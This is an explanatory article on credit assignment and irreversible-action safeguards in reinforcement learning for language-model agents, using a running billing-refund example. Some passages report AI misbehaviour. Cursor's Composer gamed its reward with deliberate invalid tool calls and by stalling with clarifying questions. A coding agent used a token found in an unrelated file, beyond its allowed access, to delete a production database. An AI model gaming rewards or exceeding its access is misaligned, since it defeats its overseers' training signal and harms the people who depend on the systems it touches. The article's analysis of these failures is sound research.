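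Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small artificial tasks, averaging over 100 runs. In one, the agent could take a shortcut straight to the goal, and the hindsight methods estimated the shortcut's advantage more accurately than the standard method even when the agent rarely took it. In another, the first choice determined the last reward, but noisy rewards arrived in between. The state version worked best, while the version that conditions on the total reward did no better than the standard method because it had to model the noise. When the researchers hid the identity of the state in a third task, only the version based on the total reward still helped. Two years later, *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described the method as still largely theoretical and demonstrated only on very simple problems.

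### Separating skill from luck

Hindsight can also improve the baseline, or expected result. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a beginner who plays football badly but wins because of a strong teammate. Ordinary training rewards everything the beginner did. With hindsight, the trainer can raise the expected result to account for the teammate's skill, so the beginner gets little credit for the win.

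Counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) extracts a summary Φ from the whole run and uses V(s, Φ) as the baseline. If Φ is independent of the action given the state, the policy update remains correct on average, and the variance of the credit is no higher than with the ordinary baseline V(s).

Suppose the trainer gets information afterward about which customers were owed a refund, which the billing critic already had in the earlier example. The baseline is then 0.92 for customers who were owed one and 0.72 for those who weren't, so hasty refunds again get +0.08 in the first case and −0.72 in the second. The variance of the credit over all cases falls by only about 7%, because whether a customer was owed money doesn't explain the failures that follow a request.

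The independence condition is easy to break. If Φ includes the message "payment accepted", it reveals that the agent paid. The baseline for those cases then becomes 0.50, the average credit for refunding becomes zero, and the agent learns nothing about its mistake. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the calculation attributes everything to chance. To keep Φ from revealing the action, they train one network to predict the action from Φ, and train Φ so that the prediction is no better with it than without it.

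One test of CCA used a game in which the agent can pick up a key, then collects apples for reward, and finally earns a small reward for opening a door if it has the key. When each apple was worth either 1 or 10, chosen at random for each game, an ordinary method with a critic needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. CCA learned to open it quickly and also beat both hindsight methods from 2019. When apples always had the same value, the ordinary method solved the game and CCA matched it. CCA did slightly worse in a simpler test with very little noise, because Φ still contained some information about the action and the method wrongly attributed part of the result to chance.

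Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), from *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023), measures how much an action contributed to getting a reward. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), the state version of hindsight credit can produce spurious credit because it conditions on the whole rewarding state, and COCOA corrects this by conditioning on a learned representation of the rewarding event.

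For a language-model agent, conditioning on the final state gives very different results from conditioning only on the outcome, because the state includes the conversation. The final state of a billing run shows whether the agent refunded at once, so the hindsight probability of a refund is either 1 or 0. Dividing it by the original 20% gives 5 or 0, which are the importance weights for a policy that always refunds. Conditioning only on the case ending correctly gives a ratio of 0.61 in every successful run. Both methods estimate the success rate of refunds correctly on average, but the second has about a fortieth of the variance if the trainer knows the ratio exactly.

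### Credit within a team of agents

When several agents share one reward, the trainer has to divide the credit among them as well as among their steps. Each agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. Calculating difference rewards directly takes a separate simulation for every agent.

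COMA, which *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced, uses a critic instead. The critic sees what all the agents did. COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over what agent i might have done:

$$A_i=Q(s,\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid s)\,Q\big(s,(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

Here **a** contains the actions of all the agents, and **a**₋ᵢ those of every agent except i. The subtracted average doesn't depend on what agent i actually did, so it doesn't bias the update.

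Suppose a second agent reviews the billing agent's payments. If the reviewer catches the mistakes in a particular case, refunding at once works as often as asking, so the refund gets zero credit. If the reviewer approves everything, the refund gets −0.32. Both figures are correct given what the reviewer did. But a billing agent with a careful reviewer rarely gets negative credit for haste, so it may be badly prepared to work without one.

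*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies difference rewards to pairs of language models that solve mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the answer. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the problem alone. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the Solver's solo reward, so the Thinker gets no credit if the Solver is right both times and negative credit if only the solo answer is right.

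The Solver produces the second answer itself, so CCPO doesn't need a model to predict the alternative. CCPO can't measure the Solver's contribution the same way, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score. The Solver's reward instead combines the team and solo results. The next table compares CCPO with giving both models the same reward, using GRPO in each case.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
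|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

CCPO's gains on MATH500 are consistent but amount to 5 to 11 problems. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so its large swings in both directions are weak evidence. With another training algorithm and an OLMo model, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500, below the 87.0% from the shared reward. CCPO also used extra answers and checks, so the methods didn't use equal compute.

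CCPO assigns credit to the Thinker's message as a whole, not to the separate steps within it. It also requires rerunning the task without one of the agents, so on a live account, earlier payments cause the same problem for it as they do for GRPO.

### Changing one action while luck stays fixed

A structural causal model can estimate what would have happened in one particular run, not just on average, if the agent had acted differently. It treats the outcome as a fixed function of the state, the action and background factors that the action doesn't influence, such as a customer's patience. The trainer infers the background factors from the finished run, changes one action and recalculates the outcome with the same factors.

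A counterfactual estimate depends on how the model links the outcomes of different actions for the same customer. This link can't be observed because each customer experiences only one of the actions. Suppose the agent paid a refund immediately and it turned out well. In all three models of the customers, asking succeeds 90% of the time and refunding immediately succeeds 50% of the time. The credit below compares each refund with the agent's usual mix of actions.

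| Assumption about the customers | Credit for a lucky refund | Credit for a failed refund | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone satisfied by a refund would also be satisfied by a request | 0 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| The two outcomes are independent | +0.08 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| Everyone whom a request would fail would be satisfied by a refund | +0.16 | −0.80 | −0.32 |

All three models predict the same success rates, so neither a log of a billion customers nor a randomized experiment could distinguish them. Restoring the case and trying both actions wouldn't distinguish them either, unless the trainer could also restore the customer's background factors. Mesnard and colleagues likewise point out that several structural models can fit the same data. This ambiguity doesn't affect the average credit, which training needs and which is −0.32 in every row. It matters when somebody uses the credit for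 a single run to explain why that case went well.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) adopts the assumption in the second row. Its method replaces some of a run's actions with fresh draws from a reference policy. It reuses the recorded outcome as long as the changed run visits the same states and takes the same actions, and draws new randomness where it doesn't. The paper correctly says that this assumption restricts only how the model represents the environment, not which environments it can describe. However, the choice of representation changes the credit for a single run, as the table shows.

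The method divides credit among many actions by replacing different subsets of them and giving each action a weighted average of its effects. The weights come from the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The credits add up to the difference between the actual reward and the reward after replacing every action.

The tests used small artificial tasks. In one, the first of a hundred actions leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where chance does. Several older methods did as well or better without added noise, but the new method beat all of them when noise was added, because the noise that two versions of a run share cancels when the trainer subtracts one from the other. In a second task, the agent needed up to 25 correct actions in a row, and only the new method, combined with a way of replaying important parts of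 past runs, still worked on chains longer than ten steps. However, it needed 16 simulated alternatives for every run and used no less simulation in total than the other methods.

A third task shows that credit depends heavily on the reference policy. An agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. Nearly every step got similar credit when the reference was random behaviour. The steps after the door got almost none when the reference was a policy that could already navigate but ignored walls.

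All of these alternatives came from new steps in a simulator, so for a billing agent, any errors in its simulator or world model would carry over into the credit.

### Language models that score their own past actions

The 2019 method needs a trained model of h, which is hard to build when an action can be any message. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own language model instead. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. This requires no alternative actions and no reruns in the environment. The scoring takes 8.3% of training time because the model only processes text it has already generated.

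HCAPO takes the average probability of an action's tokens (a geometric mean), compresses the differences by taking its fifth root, and calls the result π_hind. The weight for step t is

$$\rho_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)},\;0.8,\;1.2\right)$$

HCAPO multiplies the run's discounted reward by this weight, compares the product with the group average, and adds the result to GRPO's whole-run credit.

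HCAPO's denominator is a problem because the method compares an action with the other actions in the run, whereas the original formula compares the action's probability after the outcome is known with its probability before. Tan and colleagues justify the change by noting that the original probability is an average over all possible outcomes, but an average over the steps of one successful run is a different quantity.

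For example, a run might have two one-token actions. The first opens the customer's account, which the agent does 98% of the time whether or not the case ends well. The second is an unusual question that the agent asks 10% of the time overall, but 30% of the time in cases that end well. The correct ratios are 1 and 3, so the question should get the extra credit. HCAPO instead gives opening the account a weight of 1.12 and the question a weight of 0.88, so it can favour routine actions over decisive ones.

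As a precaution, HCAPO also sets negative hindsight credit to zero in successful runs. This removes the most useful feature of the original formula, which gives a lucky refund a credit of −0.64. In failed runs the reward is zero, so the weights have no effect. Limiting the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 keeps any damage small. In the refund example, the real rewards determine the sign of the credit, and the model's hindsight only adjusts its size. If requests have a weight of 1, the average hindsight credit for refunding is between −0.40 and −0.24, before discounting and scaling, whatever weight the refund gets within those limits.

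Agents trained with HCAPO still outperformed those trained with GRPO and GiGPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO scored 91.4% on ALFWorld's household tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. Averaging each step's hindsight value with the next step's raised the score to 96.9%. On WebShop, HCAPO scored 73.8%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO and 72.8% for GiGPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, increasing the weight on hindsight credit from 0 to 1 steadily raised the success rate from 72.8% to 87.0%.

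On seven sets of search questions, the paper reports average HCAPO scores of 44.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 48.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the seven scores it lists for each model average 43.5% and 47.3%. GiGPO's averages are 42.1% and 47.2%, so the two methods perform about equally when using the larger model.

Tan and colleagues also report that the agent learned to avoid redundant actions. But they define a redundant action as one with a low hindsight score, and training raises those scores directly. The average WebShop run shortened from about 7.8 steps to 5.8, which is better evidence that the agent became more concise. Part of that drop may come from the discount, which rewards earlier success more. A billing agent's runs could also get shorter because it stopped asking for the invoice.

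Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid asking the model anything. If an action always leads to the same next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, Bayes' rule turns the hindsight ratio into

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s')}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

where s′ is the next state. For an immediate refund, the right-hand side is 0.50/0.82 = 0.61, the same as 12.2% divided by 20%. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio as the step's credit, which gives −0.49 for refunding and +0.09 for asking. It then compares these credits among actions taken from the same state and adds the whole-run credit. The step credit is very close to a critic's TD error, except that it works with logarithms and gets its probabilities by merging identical states from eight runs.

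GraphGPO scores each merged state by its best recorded path to success, while GraphHCA averages over the recorded paths. In a direct comparison on ALFWorld with the smaller model, averaging scored 95.7%, compared with 90.1% for using the best path. But a group of eight runs still contains only one or two refunds, so the average may be based on a single case. GraphHCA also reduces the estimated chance of success by 5% for each further step, which again penalizes a request that lengthens the conversation.

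| Model | Test | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO | GraphGPO | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 71.1% | 89.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | WebShop | 64.1% | 74.2% | 68.5% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 73.4% | 93.8% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | WebShop | 75.4% | 82.0% | 73.8% | 82.0% | 82.4% |

The HCAPO figures match those Tan and colleagues published, but the GRPO and GiGPO figures differ from theirs. On WebShop with the larger model, GRPO scores higher than HCAPO in this table. The table also leaves out HCAPO's 96.9% on ALFWorld, which equals GraphHCA's result. GraphHCA's clearest advantage is therefore with the smaller model on ALFWorld. Its calculations also take only about 0.14 seconds per training iteration, compared with about 10 seconds for HCAPO's credit assignment.

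Another approach edits the finished run. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* argues that most step rewards go to actions that only look like searching or checking. Its method, CVT-RL, estimates how much a step contributes to success under a stated change, such as deleting the step or replacing it, and tests whether the change is valid. This test is very important for irreversible actions. If a trainer deletes the refund from a billing run but leaves the customer's thanks for the money, the edited record describes something that could not have happened.

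### Checking hindsight scores against real branches

A language model's account of what would have happened is model-relative on Zhang's scale, and including the result in the prompt creates another problem. If the prompt gives the outcome as "customer satisfied, refund received", almost any model will assign the refund a high probability, because the refund is already in the text. HCAPO would then raise the refund's weight, up to the limit of 1.2, even though the outcome shows only that the agent paid, not that paying was wise. Describing the outcome only as "the case ended correctly" would avoid this leak, but the model's probabilities would still have to reflect that hasty refunds are rarer among successes.

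In small artificial tasks, Harutyunyan and colleagues compared hindsight credit with the exact answer for the advantage of the shortcut, and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* does the same for the branches of skill and luck. For language-model agents, neither HCAPO nor GraphHCA reports comparing its step scores with real continuations from restored states, and no other published study seems to. Higher success rates don't show that the step scores are accurate, because an agent can improve even when many of them are wrong, as HCAPO's denominator suggests.

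Zhang recommends calibrating scores from judges and critics against interventions or continuations, and the same check would work for hindsight scores. The trainer would record runs on a test copy of the billing system, compute the scores, and select steps at random, adding extra examples of rare actions such as immediate refunds. At each selected step, the trainer would restore the system and the conversation to run two branches, one with the original action and one with an alternative drawn from the agent's policy, and let the agent finish the case in each. Repeating some branches with the same action would show how much the results vary even when the action doesn't change.

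The selected steps should come from both failed and successful runs. The correct formula gives a lucky refund −0.64 and a failed one 0. A correct score can therefore depend on how the run ended, and only its average over both endings should match the branches.

Measuring every step precisely would take too many branches, as the earlier coding-agent experiment showed. The trainer can instead group steps with similar hindsight scores and compare each group's average score with the outcomes of its branches. If outcomes vary as much as they do in the refund example, running one pair of branches at each of 200 steps would give a group's average gap with a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to reveal a score that gives hasty refunds positive credit.

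The check requires restoring earlier states, which hindsight methods are supposed to make unnecessary, so the trainer can run it only on the test copy. For real payments, the trainer could only compare average scores with the average results of a randomized experiment, which would again mean paying some refunds that nobody owed.

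## Learning from live use and limiting irreversible actions

When an agent serves real customers, a trainer can learn from the outcomes without a simulator, a test copy or an old log. But each request occurs only once, so the trainer has no group of runs to compare. The agent's mistakes also affect real people while it learns. The trainer therefore has to assign credit from a single reaction and, as far as possible, keep the agent's actions recoverable.

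### Credit from a single reaction

Users rarely grade an agent's work, but their reactions give some indication of its quality. They keep or delete an edit, repeat a question, thank the agent or complain. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns such reactions into rewards for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. After each response, a judge model reads what came next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output, and rates the response +1, 0 or −1.

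GRPO's usual credit would always be zero here, because the average of a group of one is the run's own reward. OpenClaw-RL uses the reward itself as the credit. If successes score +1 and failures −1, this is equivalent to a fixed baseline halfway between the two. In the refund example, hasty refunds then average zero and requests for the invoice average +0.8. Training still favours asking for the invoice, because making that more likely makes hasty refunds less likely. But OpenClaw-RL updates the model after every 16 samples. If all 16 came from refund requests and the agent had only these two actions, about one update in twelve would make hasty refunds more likely.

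A trainer can also use the average reward of other recent requests as the baseline. Suppose half of the requests are password questions, which end well 98% of the time, and half are refund complaints, which end well 82% of the time. The average reward is 0.90, so asking for the invoice gets zero credit on average instead of +0.08, and refunding gets −0.40 instead of −0.32. Because the baseline doesn't depend on the action, the extra −0.08 only adds noise. Keeping a separate average for each kind of request removes most of this noise, and a critic can remove more.

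Users sometimes also explain what the agent should have done. When a reply contains a correction, OpenClaw-RL's judge condenses it into a hint, and the system measures how the hint changes the model's own probabilities. In the simplest version, token y_i of a response to state s gets the credit

$$A_i=\log\pi(y_i\mid s,\text{hint})-\log\pi(y_i\mid s)$$

This resembles a hindsight ratio, but the added text is a correction rather than an outcome. If the hint "check the invoice first" lowers the probability of a one-token refund action from 20% to 2%, the credit is log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3. The main version compares the model's four most likely tokens at each position and, for personal assistants, caps each difference at 1.

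Wang and colleagues tested the method with simulated users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. They counted the sessions until the AI assistant's first response suited the user three times in a row.

| Method | Sessions, one model for all users | Sessions, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
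| Mem0, which stores notes and leaves the model unchanged | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Adding corrections raises scores a lot, but corrections work poorly alone, partly because few replies contain one. When each user had a separate model, training was no faster than keeping notes. The users wanted simple changes of style, such as less bold text or a warmer tone, so the results provide little evidence about consequential actions. Wang and colleagues warn that malicious feedback could poison a model that learns this way, and that the model may store private information.

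### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has used live training on a much larger scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. This speed keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour, but the signal is noisy enough to require large batches.

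In a live comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error, and a comparison of whole models can't show which actions improved.

Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarded examples have no direct effect on the policy gradient, but training can still make invalid calls more likely. On hard tasks, valid calls mostly earned negative credit and became less likely, which left more probability for invalid ones. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

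In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Its rate of editing fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward. A billing agent with a similar reward might keep asking for documents and never decide a case.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is riskier in live training but also easier to catch, because real users notice when the model doesn't help them. This is plausible for code that a programmer is waiting for, but much less so for a wrongful refund, which the customer is unlikely to report.

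### Harm that arrives after the reward

Composer's users typically react within an hour, but many consequences take longer to appear. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that when feedback on an agent's actions is late, other work may already depend on the mistake.

If the billing agent's reward is 1 unless the customer complains, only wrongful refusals count as failures. The credit is then −0.01 for asking and +0.04 for refunding, the same as with the stub that confirmed every payment. If the accounts department finds the wrongful refunds 30 days later, a company that releases a new version every five hours will have trained up to 144 versions on the wrong signal.

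The trainer could wait for the accounts to close before using refund cases, but the data would then come from a much older version of the agent and need importance weighting. It is quicker to deduct the expected late harm immediately. If closed accounts show that wrongful payments followed half of all hasty refunds and 5% of requests for an invoice, deducting 0.5 and 0.05 respectively restores the correct credit of −0.32 and +0.08. The trainer has to keep updating these deductions, because customers may make more false complaints once they learn that the agent pays quickly.

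### Learning to return to the start

Robot researchers also have to train agents in a world that doesn't reset itself. In a typical experiment, a person puts the equipment back after every attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a second policy to do that work. The first policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return to a starting state. A critic estimates Q_reset(s, a), which is the probability that the reset will succeed after action a, provided that a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. The first policy may act only if

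$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)>Q_{\min}$$

If the program does not permit an action, it cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. The first policy gets no data on what a cancelled action would have achieved, but the reset policy improves with practice, so the program permits more actions over time.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm learned to push a puck with half the usual number of manual resets. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth of the usual number and finished with a higher reward.

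These methods work badly when a trap is hard to avoid. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, built simulated tasks in which they can adjust how easily an agent gets stuck. In one, a robot has to pass a region that pulls it in with more force than its motors can produce. With the largest region, Leave No Trace and the other reset-free methods tested ended up trapped in nearly every run. In a copy of the task with a weaker pull, none did, which is good evidence that irreversibility, rather than the difficulty of the route, caused the failures. Even a small risk becomes serious over time. An agent with a 0.1% chance of getting stuck at each step has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps.

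### Predicting which actions can be undone

In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a robot calls a person when it is probably stuck. The method, PAINT, trains a classifier on people's labels of which states are irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can find the first one by binary search, which takes about 14 checks for a record of 10,000 steps. On difficult object-handling tasks, PAINT needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

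*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a way to estimate reversibility without labels, by measuring how often one state appears after another in recorded runs. If broken glasses always come after whole ones, breaking a glass is probably irreversible. If two states come in either order equally often, the agent can probably move between them. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that order can't distinguish an object lying out of reach on the floor from one resting safely on the table, because neither appears to change from one moment to the next. An agent's habits can also skew the estimate. For example, a billing agent may always open an account before replying, although it could easily close the account again.

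Recognizing danger is also easier than avoiding it. Shaik and Venkataraman trained a critic on labels from the simulator and let it override the robot. The share of runs that ended trapped fell from 63% to zero with a small trap, but only from 93% to 91% with the largest. A version with perfect knowledge of what was recoverable was never trapped, but it never reached the goal with the two largest traps. In another test, the critic predicted almost perfectly when a cube would slide off a table. The arm couldn't reach around the cube to stop it, so 95% of runs under the harder conditions still ended with the cube on the floor.

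Software agents have an advantage because a program can hold back a tool call before it takes effect, so a good prediction is enough to prevent an irreversible action. The labelling method also works for software agents. A person could find the point of no return in a 60-turn run with about six checks, though a run that sends an email and makes a payment has two such points.

PAINT assumes that the best policy never has to leave the recoverable states, but a billing agent's best policy does, because refunding a customer who is owed money is both irreversible and correct. A trainer will also notice a stuck robot because it stops learning, whereas a billing agent that pays a wrongful refund moves on to the next customer.

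### Undo, compensation and approval

Engineers can try to make fewer actions irreversible instead of predicting which ones are. Patil and colleagues' GoEX system runs an agent's actions first and lets a person judge the results, which is often easier than judging the code beforehand. Where possible, it relies on undo. For example, it could copy an email before deleting it. Patil and colleagues also count deleting a sent Slack message as undo, but by Waghmare and Sufi's standard, that restores the earlier state only if nobody has read the message. Where no undo exists, GoEX limits the possible damage, for instance by allowing an agent to read emails but not send them.

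*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies undo to the repair of cloud systems. It groups up to 20 commands into a transaction, records the state, runs the commands and compares a severity score before and after. The score is based on alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. If severity has risen, a separate agent undoes the commands in reverse order. In one example, a faulty update raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. A sound update may raise severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and the system keeps it because it compares severity only at the end of the transaction.

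STRATUS requires every command to have a matching undo, so it rejects destructive commands or replaces them. For example, it replaces a file deletion with a move to a backup volume. STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. That figure compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of undo, though Chen and colleagues consider undoing and retrying essential to the harder repairs. They acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an application keeps its own state or deals with outside services.

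To undo an action, an agent also has to know what happened. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests recovery separately from ordinary task skill, found severe duplicate side effects when a service carried out a request but its confirmation got lost. A billing agent that sees no confirmation may issue the same refund again. It should check whether the refund went through before retrying, or attach a unique number to each refund so the bank can reject a repeat.

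A staged commit delays the irreversible action. The billing agent could put its refunds in a queue that the company pays at the end of the day. Until then, the agent can revise them, and the trainer can try alternatives from the same state, as long as nobody has told the customer.

Compensating for an irreversible action afterward changes the action's true credit. Suppose the company recovers 60% of wrongful payments, and each attempt costs the equivalent of 0.1 of a success. Refunding at once is then worth 0.75 and asking first is worth 0.925, so the credit for a hasty refund changes from −0.32 to −0.14. The −0.14 figure is correct as long as the company actually pursues the money.

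Requiring human approval can prevent an action, but only if the reviewer pays attention. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) cites research in which managers reviewed documents less carefully when they believed an "AI employee" had produced them. Asking for approval at every step would probably make reviewers even less careful, which is a reason to save approval for irreversible actions.

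### How approval and undo change the credit

When an approval gate blocks an action, the trainer can't see what the action would have done. Suppose a reviewer approves every hasty refund to a customer who is owed one and blocks the rest. The credit that hasty refunds receive then depends on how the trainer records the blocked ones.

| Treatment of a blocked refund | Average reward after proposing a refund | Credit for asking | Credit for proposing a refund |
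|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the case from training | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Count it as a failure | 0.50 | +0.08 | −0.32 |
| Let the agent ask for the invoice, and score the ending | 0.95 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| The same, minus 0.2 for each block | 0.85 | +0.01 | −0.04 |

Dropping the blocked cases from the training data repeats Cursor's mistake with invalid tool calls. Only the good refunds remain, so training encourages the agent to propose more refunds. Counting each block as a failure gives the right credit here, but only because this reviewer is never wrong. If the reviewer blocks every refund above a certain amount, the overlap condition fails and the data can't show whether any of those refunds were justified.

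The credit in the third row is accurate for the agent and reviewer together, because proposing a refund and letting the reviewer catch mistakes ends well more often. But it ignores the reviewer's time and, like COMA's credit, leaves the agent dependent on a careful reviewer. Penalizing the agent each time the reviewer blocks a proposal corrects this. The penalty must exceed 0.1 for hasty proposals to earn negative credit.

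An agent also has no reason to check first if its mistakes can be undone without a recorded penalty, for example if the company can cancel a queued refund and start again. In STRATUS, a failed repair that goes from 15 to 30 and back appears from outside as 15 to 15. STRATUS doesn't train its models, but a trainer who scored only the visible states would give the failed repair zero credit rather than a penalty. As in a sandbox, the scorer has to record the harm before it is undone. If the trainer penalized the undo itself, an agent might leave its mistakes in place.

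### Penalties for lost options

A trainer can't list every kind of harm in advance, so some researchers have proposed penalizing an agent whenever it reduces what is still possible. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018. It compares the current state s_t with a baseline state b_t, which is how things would stand if the agent had done nothing:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\frac{\beta}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(\rho(b_t,s)-\rho(s_t,s),\,0\big)$$

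Here ρ(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s on a scale from 0 to 1, S is the set of states considered, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is larger for actions that put more states out of reach.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses goals in place of states. The trainer picks n extra goals, which can be random, and estimates how well the agent could achieve each one after action a and after doing nothing (∅). Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward becomes

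$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The absolute value also penalizes gains. This discourages an agent from collecting powers it doesn't need, such as a password with wide access, but it can discourage useful improvements too.

For the billing agent, suppose S contains only two states, one where the company has the money and one where the customer has it. Doing nothing keeps both states reachable, but paying makes the first unreachable, so each payment carries a penalty of β/2. With β = 0.2, a hasty refund is worth 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Asking leads to a payment in half of cases, so its average penalty is 0.05 and it is worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The credit becomes −0.36 for the hasty refund and +0.09 for asking, a small change in the right direction.

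The penalty's main weakness is that it is the same for a correct refund as for a wrongful one. Once β exceeds 2, the penalty for a payment is larger than the reward for a correct ending, and the best policy is to refuse everybody, which is right for only half of the customers. PAINT's penalty has this problem in an extreme form, because it gives every irreversible state a reward lower than any the task can offer.

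The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses reward when a colleague pays a refund, so it has a reason to interfere. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent can reduce its penalty by undoing its own good work, for example by charging a customer's card again after a correct refund. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems but can miss delayed effects.

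There is also no neutral way to define the states. At a fine enough level of detail, every action is irreversible, since even reading a file changes a log. Somebody has to decide which differences between states matter, which is much of the work the penalty was meant to avoid. Researchers have mostly tested these methods in grid worlds and simple games, where the possible states are known. On real systems, the penalty would depend on the agent's own estimate of which states it can still reach.

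### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to Aquino, it was a Cursor coding agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. When it ran into mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, and the volume had the same name in staging and production. The incident took nine seconds. Thirty hours later, the founder, Jer Crane, was still working to restore service.

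Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token covered the whole customer account, the widest access Railway offers. A deletion through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but one through the API took effect at once and made the volume's backups appear to be gone. Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

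| Measure | Probable effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Safety rules in the agent's instructions | None, because PocketOS already had them |
| Approval by a person | Uncertain, because the volume had the same name in both environments |
| Penalty for lost options | Little, if the agent believed that it was deleting a test volume |
| Token limited to the staging environment | Railway would have refused the deletion |
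| 48-hour delay on every deletion | The deletion would have gone ahead, but PocketOS could have undone it immediately |

A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and Railway already offered one. The delay is still the better general safeguard, because it also works when an agent legitimately has access to production and makes a mistake there. It works regardless of what the agent believes or whether a reviewer is alert, but somebody has to notice the mistake in time. Crane's phone filled with messages almost immediately after the deletion, but a 48-hour delay wouldn't help with a wrongful refund that first shows up in the monthly accounts.

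A program trained to predict reversibility from deletions made through the dashboard would also have been wrong in this case. It would have predicted that a deleted volume could be recovered, as it could be in the dashboard, but volumes deleted through the programming interface could not be recovered.

An agent trained on live use might have learned little from the incident. With scores limited to −1, 0 and +1, the penalty for deleting a company's database is no larger than the penalty for using too much bold text in an answer. If the trainer had scored the run only after Railway recovered the data, it might not have penalized the deletion at all.
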